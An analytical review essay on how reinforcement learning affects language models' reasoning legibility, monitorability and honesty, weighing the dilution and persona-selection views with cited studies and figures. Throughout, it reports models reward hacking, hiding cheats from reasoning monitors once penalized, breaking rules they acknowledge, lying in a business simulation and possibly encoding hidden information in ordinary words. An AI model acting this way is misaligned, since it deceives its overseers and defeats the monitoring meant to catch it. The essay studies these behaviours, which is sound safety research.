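Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that this would still be drift. On a problem that people nearly always get wrong, a model that kept their reasoning and improved only its answers would be writing faulty reasoning followed by correct answers, so its words would no longer mean what they meant to people. They are right about that case, but a model can also improve by reasoning better in ordinary language. The theorem doesn't show which of these changes RL will favour, and Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply the required drift rises in practice.

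### Tests on small models

Their experiments address a narrower hypothesis, that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If the base model can already solve a task, RL can sharpen existing behaviour and, by the argument of RL's Razor, should stay close to the starting policy. If the task is new, RL has to find new behaviour, which need not be expressed in normal language.

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained each model separately with RLVR and with SFT on worked solutions, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all. For RLVR, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only the final answer.

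To measure legibility, the researchers cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each fragment without seeing the problem and guessed the answer it was leading to. In one example, a shopper spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, so a reader who has seen both amounts can guess that the total will be $16. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

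| Model | Base accuracy | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility of RLVR text relative to SFT | The same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

*Legibility figures are areas between the two methods' curves. Negative values mean that the readers followed the SFT text better.*

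The base models often answered a problem, then invented further problems and answered those too. RLVR scored only the last answer, so a model could raise its reward just by learning to stop. The table instead counts an answer as correct if the model got the original problem right, even if it then carried on. By this measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, and about two-thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop. Llama's accuracy rose roughly threefold and Gemma's roughly fourfold, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign of new behaviour.

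The pattern fits their hypothesis. RLVR text was harder to follow than SFT text for the two models that had more to learn, and about as easy to follow for Qwen. The last column compares checkpoints with similar scores, so differences in accuracy probably don't explain the gap.

But this compares RLVR models with SFT models, not with the same models before RL. The SFT models learned from worked solutions written for this dataset, which may have made their reasoning easier to follow than the base models'. RLVR models could therefore be less legible than SFT models even if RLVR left legibility unchanged. Measuring the base models' reasoning in the same way would show whether RLVR changed it.

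The evidence that Llama and Gemma learned something new is also weak. A model that solves each problem 8% of the time would solve 99.5% of problems at least once in 64 attempts. By the standard of the pass@k studies in the previous section, RL would only be making it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Sullivan and Koller did not measure pass@k. Qwen also differs from the other two models in size and in how good it already was at mathematics, so comparing the three can't isolate the effect of novelty.

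The size of the difference is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state the scale of the areas. They are probably sums over the ten cut-off points, since another area it reports is too large to be anything else. If so, Llama's −0.24 is an average difference of less than three percentage points per cut-off.

Two published examples from the Llama model trained with RLVR are odd and repetitive but easy to understand. In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The model correctly answers $70, but its reasoning calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog". In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" instead of 25 − 2 = 23. Sullivan and Koller point out that this is far milder than the illegible text found in some frontier models.

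Sullivan and Koller also tested whether models with the same training drifted in the same direction, using the other four runs of the same kind as readers. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models understood one another less well than the SFT models did, by 0.17 and 0.09, but for Qwen they did better, by 0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own usage, so even a model trained on the same tasks might be a poor monitor. The SFT models may instead have understood one another well because they had all imitated the same solutions.

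### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Evidence from frontier models is more striking but less controlled. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the research organization METR. Fragments such as "Ear illusions" appear in it just before the model turns to its final code. They also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who found illegible text in the internal reasoning of several companies' models.

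Sullivan and Koller describe work by Jose (2025), who found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Performance dropped considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts, so the apparent nonsense was useful. Sullivan and Koller infer that the models could read it.

That inference may be too strong. A language model does some computation at every token, so deleting tokens removes computing steps whatever the text means. Replacing the nonsense with unrelated text of the same length would help to separate the two explanations. If performance recovered, the model had needed the extra computing steps rather than the nonsense itself.

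RL may not be necessary for illegible language either. Zhu and colleagues (2026), also cited by Sullivan and Koller, used prompts alone to make models compress text into a form that people can't read but other models can use with little loss. The models could evidently already read and write such text. RL might make a model use it more often, which would be a form of sharpening.

Drift can also show up as jargon in the text that users see. Some users of Anthropic's Claude models complain about a style they call "Claudish", and one of them has built a translator for it. The translator's example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", means that only owners can merge. The words are all English and a programmer can work out the meaning, but few people would put it that way. The example doesn't show which stage of training produced the style.

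Reasoning can also stop matching the answer while remaining readable. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao et al., 2026) studied models that find an object in a photograph to suit a purpose, such as a bucket for someone who needs to hold soapy water. The model reasons about which object to choose and then draws a box around it, and standard RL rewards only the position of the box. RL made the boxes more accurate, but in 15.8% of the cases that the model newly got right, its reasoning had picked a different object from the one in the box, 2.4 times the rate before RL.

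We would expect this from the reward equation at the start of the section, because a correct boxed answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it was about the bucket or a sponge. For someone overseeing the model, fluent reasoning about the wrong object may be worse than gibberish, because it gives no sign of a problem.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model can also become harder to follow by writing less of its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

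The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. By AISI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

Improvement in a model's ability to reason without writing is unrelated to strange vocabulary, and RL may not be the main cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data. This ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value means better imitation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad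 for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence linking lower perplexity to reasoning without writing.

As models get better at predicting what people write, they need to write out less of their reasoning. One plausible reason is that people leave out many of their own steps. A textbook may go from one equation to the next with only "it follows that" in between, and a model can predict the second equation well only if it does the missing step internally. If so, models write out less reasoning partly because they have learned to imitate human writing well.

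Architecture complicates the comparison further. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can think for longer before producing each token. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its input through the same layers several times. If so, some of the jump from six minutes to 40 may come from the new design rather than from more RL.

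The evidence on RL is clearer, though mixed, for a related ability, controlling what the reasoning reveals. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published a test that gives models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that more than 13 frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. One model used a forbidden word four more times after noting that it had used it.

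In that study, RLVR reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. Eight months later, OpenAI found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase it. Both results could hold, because RL on different tasks could have different effects. Control also fell as reasoning grew longer, so the earlier drop may be partly because RL taught the models to write more. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They left content out only when explicitly told to, and AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

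OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and they are even less direct measures of language drift. A model that solves a problem silently and then writes one plain English sentence has not moved away from human language, and a model that can avoid a word on request has become better at following human instructions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a possible by-product of RLVR. The 2026 evidence from frontier models mostly supports the claim that models are harder to monitor, which is different from the claim that their language is less human.

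### How much does readable reasoning prove?

Byrnes argues that the readability of models' reasoning shows that RLVR has had limited influence. He says really inscrutable reasoning would look like tokens picked at random from many languages and scripts. Today's reasoning is sometimes odd, but it is far closer to ordinary English than to that.

The observation is correct, and it helps correct the impression left by collections of the strangest passages. Sullivan and Koller's experiments also support it, since their trained models still wrote simple English sentences. Byrnes compares RLVR with the education of a teenager who starts with a first course in number theory and ends up at the frontier of the subject. The teenager would not understand the notes he or she later wrote as an adult, but the reasoning of language models has not changed that much.

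The weak point in Byrnes's argument is his premise that nothing in RLVR keeps the reasoning legible. RL tends to settle on solutions close to the starting policy, which already wrote English. The model also has to use its own earlier reasoning as input. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on long examples of reasoning before RLVR begins, and DeepSeek's penalty on mixed languages shows that they can also act on the text directly during RL. A model could therefore go through a great deal of RL and still write readable English, which makes legibility weaker evidence about the amount of RL than Byrnes suggests.

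Random tokens are also an extreme standard, because a model could attach new meanings to familiar words long before its text looked random. Suppose people use "so" and "thus" equally often, and a model learns to write "so" when an intermediate result is even and "thus" when it is odd. If even and odd results are equally common, the two words keep their human frequencies but now carry information that no reader would notice. None of the studies here found such a code, but counting ordinary words would not reveal one, nor would it reveal the reasoning about the wrong object in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

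### Can developers keep reasoning readable without losing performance?

Sun and colleagues found an exception to Sullivan and Koller's pessimistic interpretation of their third theorem, under which every improvement in readability would reduce performance. DeepSeek's experience with language mixing fits that interpretation. Sun and colleagues added one reward for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely, calculated from the model's own probabilities, and another for agreement between the reasoning and the bounding box. Neither required people to label reasoning. The model's reasoning identified the right object more often than it did after RL on box position alone. Box accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than with supervised fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one.

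The exception may depend on the task. People can easily choose an object that holds water, so the reasoning that best supports the right answer is also the reasoning a person would give. The theorem's worrying case is a problem that people can't solve, which this experiment doesn't cover.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a more general method, which adds a separate training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method improved monitorability in models that had become harder to monitor because they had compressed their reasoning, learned to evade a monitor, or been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without these problems.

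The method rewards reasoning that reduces uncertainty about the output, whether or not it is in human language. A private code could do that for any reader who knew the code. The improvement for outside monitors suggests that the models in these tests did not develop such a code, perhaps because their reasoning started close to English and could be informative without moving away from it.

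## Do honesty and restraint learned from people hold up under reward?

A model can keep writing plain English and still lose the honesty and restraint it learned from people. Researchers disagree about whether RL has this effect. Some think it weakens conduct learned from people because it reinforces whatever scores well. Others think post-training mostly selects and refines a human-like character learned in pretraining, so the model's conduct depends on which character the training favours.

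### The dilution argument

Byrnes makes the case for dilution in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). It has four steps:

1. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting what people write, and its habits come from the same source. People who act kindly in text seldom turn out to be planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them seldom does either.
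2. RL with checkable rewards reinforces whatever passes the check.
3. Some of what passes is dishonest, and the reward does not count that against it.
4. So the more of a model's behaviour comes from RL, the less its conduct resembles that of people.

Byrnes illustrates this by dividing a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would give way to betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as incoherence and grumpiness. Pretraining leaves much more lasting niceness than treacherous niceness. RLHF then removes most of the incoherence and grumpiness, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both grow and their ratio stays the same. RLVR selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour the treacherous kind. He describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers get more competence but a worse ratio.

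Byrnes's diagram has no numbers, but an invented example illustrates how much depends on how fast RLVR raises the ratio of treacherous to lasting niceness. Suppose that ratio starts at 1 to 12. Raising a skill's success rate from 0.1% to 90% takes about ten doublings. If each doubling raises the ratio by 20%, about a third of the model's nice behaviour ends up treacherous. At 50% per doubling, more than four-fifths does. If the ratio doesn't rise at all, RLVR does no harm to conduct, however long training lasts. Byrnes thinks developers can slow the rise by fixing faulty training tasks, but says he doesn't know whether they can stop it.

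Rewarding good conduct directly may not solve the problem. Byrnes argues that strong optimization turns a rule such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because the training process can only penalize the lies it detects. He also rejects the idea that an agent will generalize from the many situations where cooperation benefits it to the few where it doesn't. In his view, people cooperate in those few situations because of social instincts, which RL on task success does not supply.

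Byrnes's main concern is a future kind of AI that would learn by RL without imitating people. He considers the language models of 2025 mostly nice, and his prediction that they will get worse depends on RLVR growing a great deal. He offers little evidence that RLVR has already started to make them worse, citing only the general argument and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did.

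One objection is that a model that behaves badly after RL may never have behaved well. Early chatbots were never reliably well behaved. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats in 2023, before reasoning training was common, and Byrnes himself mentions it as a case where imitation did not generalize in a human-like way. Showing that RL eroded a model's good conduct therefore requires measuring that conduct before RL.

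The fourth step also needs a further assumption, because RL optimizes a norm away only if breaking it earns more reward. A model that can solve its tasks honestly, and whose checker accepts only honest solutions, gains nothing by cheating. Its honesty could still drift or be lost through forgetting, but neither process pushes it steadily towards dishonesty. The dilution argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are too hard for the model to do honestly, or whose checkers have loopholes. Developers probably can't avoid such tasks if they want models to keep improving.

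A different objection, from a reader of the 2026 essay, was that people pursue goals without being ruthless, so RL on top of human imitation might produce an agent with human-like goals. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models in a sealed box make scientific progress for thousands of years. He argues that they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what works, and that over the centuries this selection would replace whatever came from pretraining. The reader answered that human scientists also select ideas by what works, and their social instincts survive it. Byrnes's reply explains how dilution might happen over a very long period, but not how much to expect in a training run that lasts weeks or months.

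### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out the opposing view, which they do not claim to have originated. On this view, a base model has to learn to simulate the people and characters in text, including their goals and temperaments, to predict that text well. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Rewarding a response makes the model more like a character who would give it.

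This theory doesn't predict that the Assistant will be good, since human text contains plenty of liars and cheats. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The theory can accommodate this dishonesty because some people behave this way in business.

The theory implies that small choices in training can have wide effects on character. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to deny knowing the instructions or to say that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the denial is false, and Marks and colleagues expect a model trained to give it to become more willing to lie in general.

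They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. One possibility they discuss is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If developers train for user engagement, for example, the model might switch to whichever character keeps a given user talking. Each character would be recognizably human and none would want to maximize engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it, which is close to what Byrnes fears.

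Most of the theory's support comes from models that had less RL than developers may use in future, an obvious weakness that Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Networks trained by RL from a random start, such as those that mastered chess and Go, become capable agents without any human character to draw on, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues expect the theory to weaken if post-training grows enormously or includes tasks no person does, such as operating factories in hundreds of places at once. They have the impression that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

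*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the theory for current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. Human text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so RL would have to extend the Assistant's character into situations that no character in the training data has faced. It would do this by rewarding mathematics and programming, which is not how people develop their values. One commenter replied that the character need not break suddenly, because traits that developers have strengthened throughout training will probably persist as the model improves. The commenter worried instead about a character that had only pretended to be good and would stop once it had enough power.

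The two views lead to different expectations about what happens as RL grows.

| Change in training | Dilution | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|
| More RL with checkers that accept cheating | Conduct gets worse | Conduct gets worse if the cheating suggests a bad character |
| The same RL, with permission to cheat in the prompt | Little improvement, because the reward is the same | Misconduct elsewhere stays rare |
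| More RL with sound checkers | Conduct probably still gets worse, but slowly | Conduct changes little |
| More examples of good AI conduct in pretraining | The benefit fades as RL grows | The benefit lasts |

*Predictions inferred from the simplest version of each view.*

### When learning to cheat changes other conduct

The second row describes an experiment that researchers have run in several forms. It grew out of a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the training data mentioned neither. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues treat it as a leading piece of evidence for their theory.

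According to Marks and colleagues, training the Assistant to secretly put security holes in someone's code makes it more malicious in general because a person who would do that is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. Measurements inside the network support this account. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controlled much of the misconduct, which rose when they strengthened the pattern and fell when they weakened it. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

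The remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the insecure code in the training data and changes the request so that it explicitly asks for insecure code. The model still learns to write insecure code but does not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Those experiments used fine-tuning on examples, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar spread of misconduct from RL. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from the company's real RL training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other settings. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but largely did not misbehave elsewhere. Because the researchers gave the model information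 about the cheats, the experiment is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often ordinary training teaches a model to cheat.

Simple selection by reward can produce part of this result, even though the same cheating earned the same reward in both cases. The result is therefore less clear support for persona selection than it first appears. Suppose a model has three dispositions: to cheat regardless of its instructions (0.1% of the time), to cheat only with permission (5%), and never to cheat (the rest). Suppose also that only cheating passes the test. If the prompt doesn't permit cheating, only the first disposition earns reward, and RL ends with a model that always cheats. If the prompt does permit it, the first two earn the same reward, and RL that keeps their proportions ends with a model that cheats without permission in 0.1/5.1, or about 2%, of cases.

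The success of inoculation prompting shows that what RL selects depends on the context as well as the reward, which is a problem for any version of the dilution argument that considers only the amount of RL. It does not show that RL leaves character unchanged. Simple selection still has trouble explaining why a model that learns to cheat on code would start talking about world domination. Explaining that requires some link between different kinds of misconduct, and human text is the natural place for a model to have learned one.

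Heavier training may weaken inoculation prompting. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic found that training for more passes through the data sometimes reduced its effect. The researchers tried to predict which prompts would work by measuring how strongly each one brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, but this correlated only loosely with how well the prompt protected the model. They cite work by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation prompts reduced reward hacking during RL itself.

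### Does good conduct from pretraining last?

If human text supplies the characters, developers might improve a model's conduct by changing the text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI behaviour to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistant still behaved worse if the added descriptions were of bad behaviour and better if they were of good behaviour, as persona selection predicts.

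*The Best Way to Align an LLM* presents pretraining on good examples as more effective than any method developers are known to use. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this kind of evidence, since an effect that survives brief fine-tuning might not survive very long RL training.

The earlier example of a policy that cheats once in a thousand attempts suggests that what developers reward after pretraining determines how long the benefit of a good start lasts. If cheating still earns more reward than honest work, making it rarer at the start delays its spread but does not prevent it. If the two earn the same reward, however, the initial proportions can permanently decide the outcome, so a better start may matter a great deal.

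Researchers who look inside the networks find considerable continuity between base models and post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activity of several models that represents how much the model is acting as an assistant. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Other researchers have found that tools for identifying concepts in a base model usually still work after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that concepts inherited from human text may be easier to recognize than concepts the model develops during RL. If so, researchers would find continuity even in a model that had changed a great deal.

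One of their own experiments suggests that some restraint first appears in post-training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. In the text, a user was flipping the coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one that would help harm people. In one example, where heads meant the harmless task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the text. The base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

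The result is a problem for both views. The Assistant was not speaking at that point in the text, so if post-training changes only the Assistant's character, it's unclear why the Assistant's preferences affected the coin. And according to the dilution argument, a model's niceness comes from pretraining, but here the aversion to harm was stronger after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so we can't tell from it whether RL was responsible. Still, the result means we can't assume that a well-behaved model's imitated conduct has survived.

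### Rewarding honesty can reward concealment

RL can train good conduct directly by taking away reward when a model cheats, but the penalty applies only to what the training process can detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), presents a case study of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning.

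Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its cheats unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention a smaller share of its cheats in the first run.

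The 36.4% is a share of the cheats, not of all attempts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cheats roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while cheats that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

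This is a real example of a rule against cheating becoming a rule against getting caught, as Byrnes predicts. But the experiment involved one small run, and a model can stop mentioning something without intending to hide it. The penalty also applied to text that developers rely on to detect cheating, so the result doesn't show that every penalty for dishonesty fails.

Developers could also have the model flag its own cheating and exclude the flagged attempts from training, but this proposal has the same weakness. Suppose a model flags 95% of its cheats. The remaining 5% still earn reward, so RL favours the reasoning the model used to excuse them, and over time the model may flag fewer cheats. A perfectly honest model would avoid this problem, but developers would then have much less need for the method.

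Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests more generally that developers can apply only a limited amount of selection pressure through any given set of tests for good behaviour. If they select too hard, the model changes in ways those tests don't detect. Redwood compares this to training against a fixed reward model, which a language model eventually learns to exploit by using words that score highly, such as "wedding". Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves show the same pattern.

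It can be hard to tell real restraint from a wish to look good, even when a model explains its choice. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz cites a passage where Argon considers hijacking a compiler and decides against it. Its stated reason is that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A person might also refrain from cheating for fear of exposure, but this kind of restraint might disappear when the model believes nobody is watching. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that it is unclear how much this affects its results.

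### How often current models cheat

Public tests show very large differences between models. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

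The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar test called CheatBench. The test checks for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026).

| Developer or model | Frontier Hazard Tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
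| Muse Spark 1.3 | | 39% |
| xAI's Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| DeepSeek | | 75% |

*Cheating rates as reported by iAfrica and IT Brew. Blank cells mean that their reports give no figure.*

Broadly the same developers' models cheat most on both tests, but the rates differ. Opus 5.5, for example, cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on the other test. These rates depend heavily on the tasks chosen and on what counts as cheating, so a rate of 4.1% does not show how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

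We also can't tell from these cheating rates whether RL wears away human norms, because developers don't publish how much RL each model had. The models also differ in pretraining data, in the quality of their RL tasks and in how much honesty training they had. GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat rarely because its developers fixed the loopholes in their tasks, because they trained it specifically not to cheat, or because it recognizes this kind of test. An open-weight model may cheat often because it had a lot of RL on faulty tasks or because nobody trained it in restraint. The dilution argument can explain the high rates and persona selection can explain the low ones, but explaining a result after seeing it is weak evidence for either idea.

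The comparison counts against the simplest version of the dilution argument, in which heavy RL always leads to frequent cheating. The leading models almost certainly went through heavy RL, and some of them seldom cheat on these tests, though it is harder to say why.

Good conduct also consists of separate traits, which RL need not raise or lower together. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI processes. The attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) concludes from such results that a model's performance can vary significantly with the type of test. The two figures for Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from different models, so they don't show this variation within one model, but they do suggest that a developer can reduce one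 kind of misconduct while releasing models that show another.

### Knowing the rules and breaking them

AISI, a UK government institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or taking an explicitly prohibited action. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and AISI treats its figures as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. All five models in the study cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

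The models often seemed to recognize the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. The Next Web reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time.

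So the models had kept what they learned from people about rules, or at least could still put it into words, but it did not reliably control what they did. This resembles the experiment with Alice and Bob, where RL removed a disposition but left the knowledge behind it intact. We would also expect this pattern if reward favours policies that find reasons to allow shortcuts that earn reward. But people also break rules they understand and make excuses for it, so the same behaviour could come from imitation. AISI's study examined finished models, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

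Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can be an effective way to manage cheating. If such an instruction restores honest work, the model can still work honestly, and its default behaviour may partly reflect a prediction of what the user will accept. Mazeika also thinks RL may have accidentally trained some models to hide their cheating from monitors, and an instruction might not help with that.

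Some detected cheating may not be dishonest. In a review of past evaluations, the US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. But searching the web for a known fix is usually good practice for a programmer. NIST had people check each case of successful cheating it reported, and still warns against treating its figures as an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

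### One model, increasing amounts of RL

The most direct test would be to measure a single model's norms repeatedly as RL continues. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* suggests that weak RL may mostly select among existing characters, while strong RL replaces them with something less human. It also asks where the transition happens and how to measure it.

Such an experiment would start from a model trained to act as an assistant only by imitation, since a base model doesn't answer questions consistently enough for a fair comparison. Researchers would test its honesty and restraint before any RL and again after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates, with no other training in between, including training in good character. The tests should cover situations unlike the RL tasks, including some where dishonesty would help the model and it sees no sign that anyone is checking.

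At least three versions of the RL stage would be useful: one with sound checkers, one with checkers that accept cheating, and one with the same faulty checkers and a prompt that permits cheating. If conduct worsened at similar rates in all three, that would strongly support the dilution argument. If it worsened only with faulty checkers and no permission, that would favor persona selection. The version with sound checkers matters most because neither side could blame a loophole for the result.

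To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dishonesty from 1% to 2%, the experiment would need about 2,300 attempts at each stage. It would also need several training runs of each version, because chance affects when a model begins to cheat. Afterward, researchers could give each model a few honest demonstrations and measure how quickly its conduct recovered. A quick recovery would suggest that RL had weakened the model's honest disposition without removing it.

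Some published work contains parts of this design. Deng and colleagues followed cheating through 325 RL runs, but only on the training tasks. Google's analysis compared the start and end of a run and included a useful comparison run, but it measured cheating and its disclosure, not honesty in other situations. Anthropic's November 2025 experiment is the closest, because it followed a model through RL and also tested its conduct outside the training tasks. However, the researchers first gave the model information about how to cheat, so the experiment is weak evidence of what long RL with sound checkers would do to a model's honesty.
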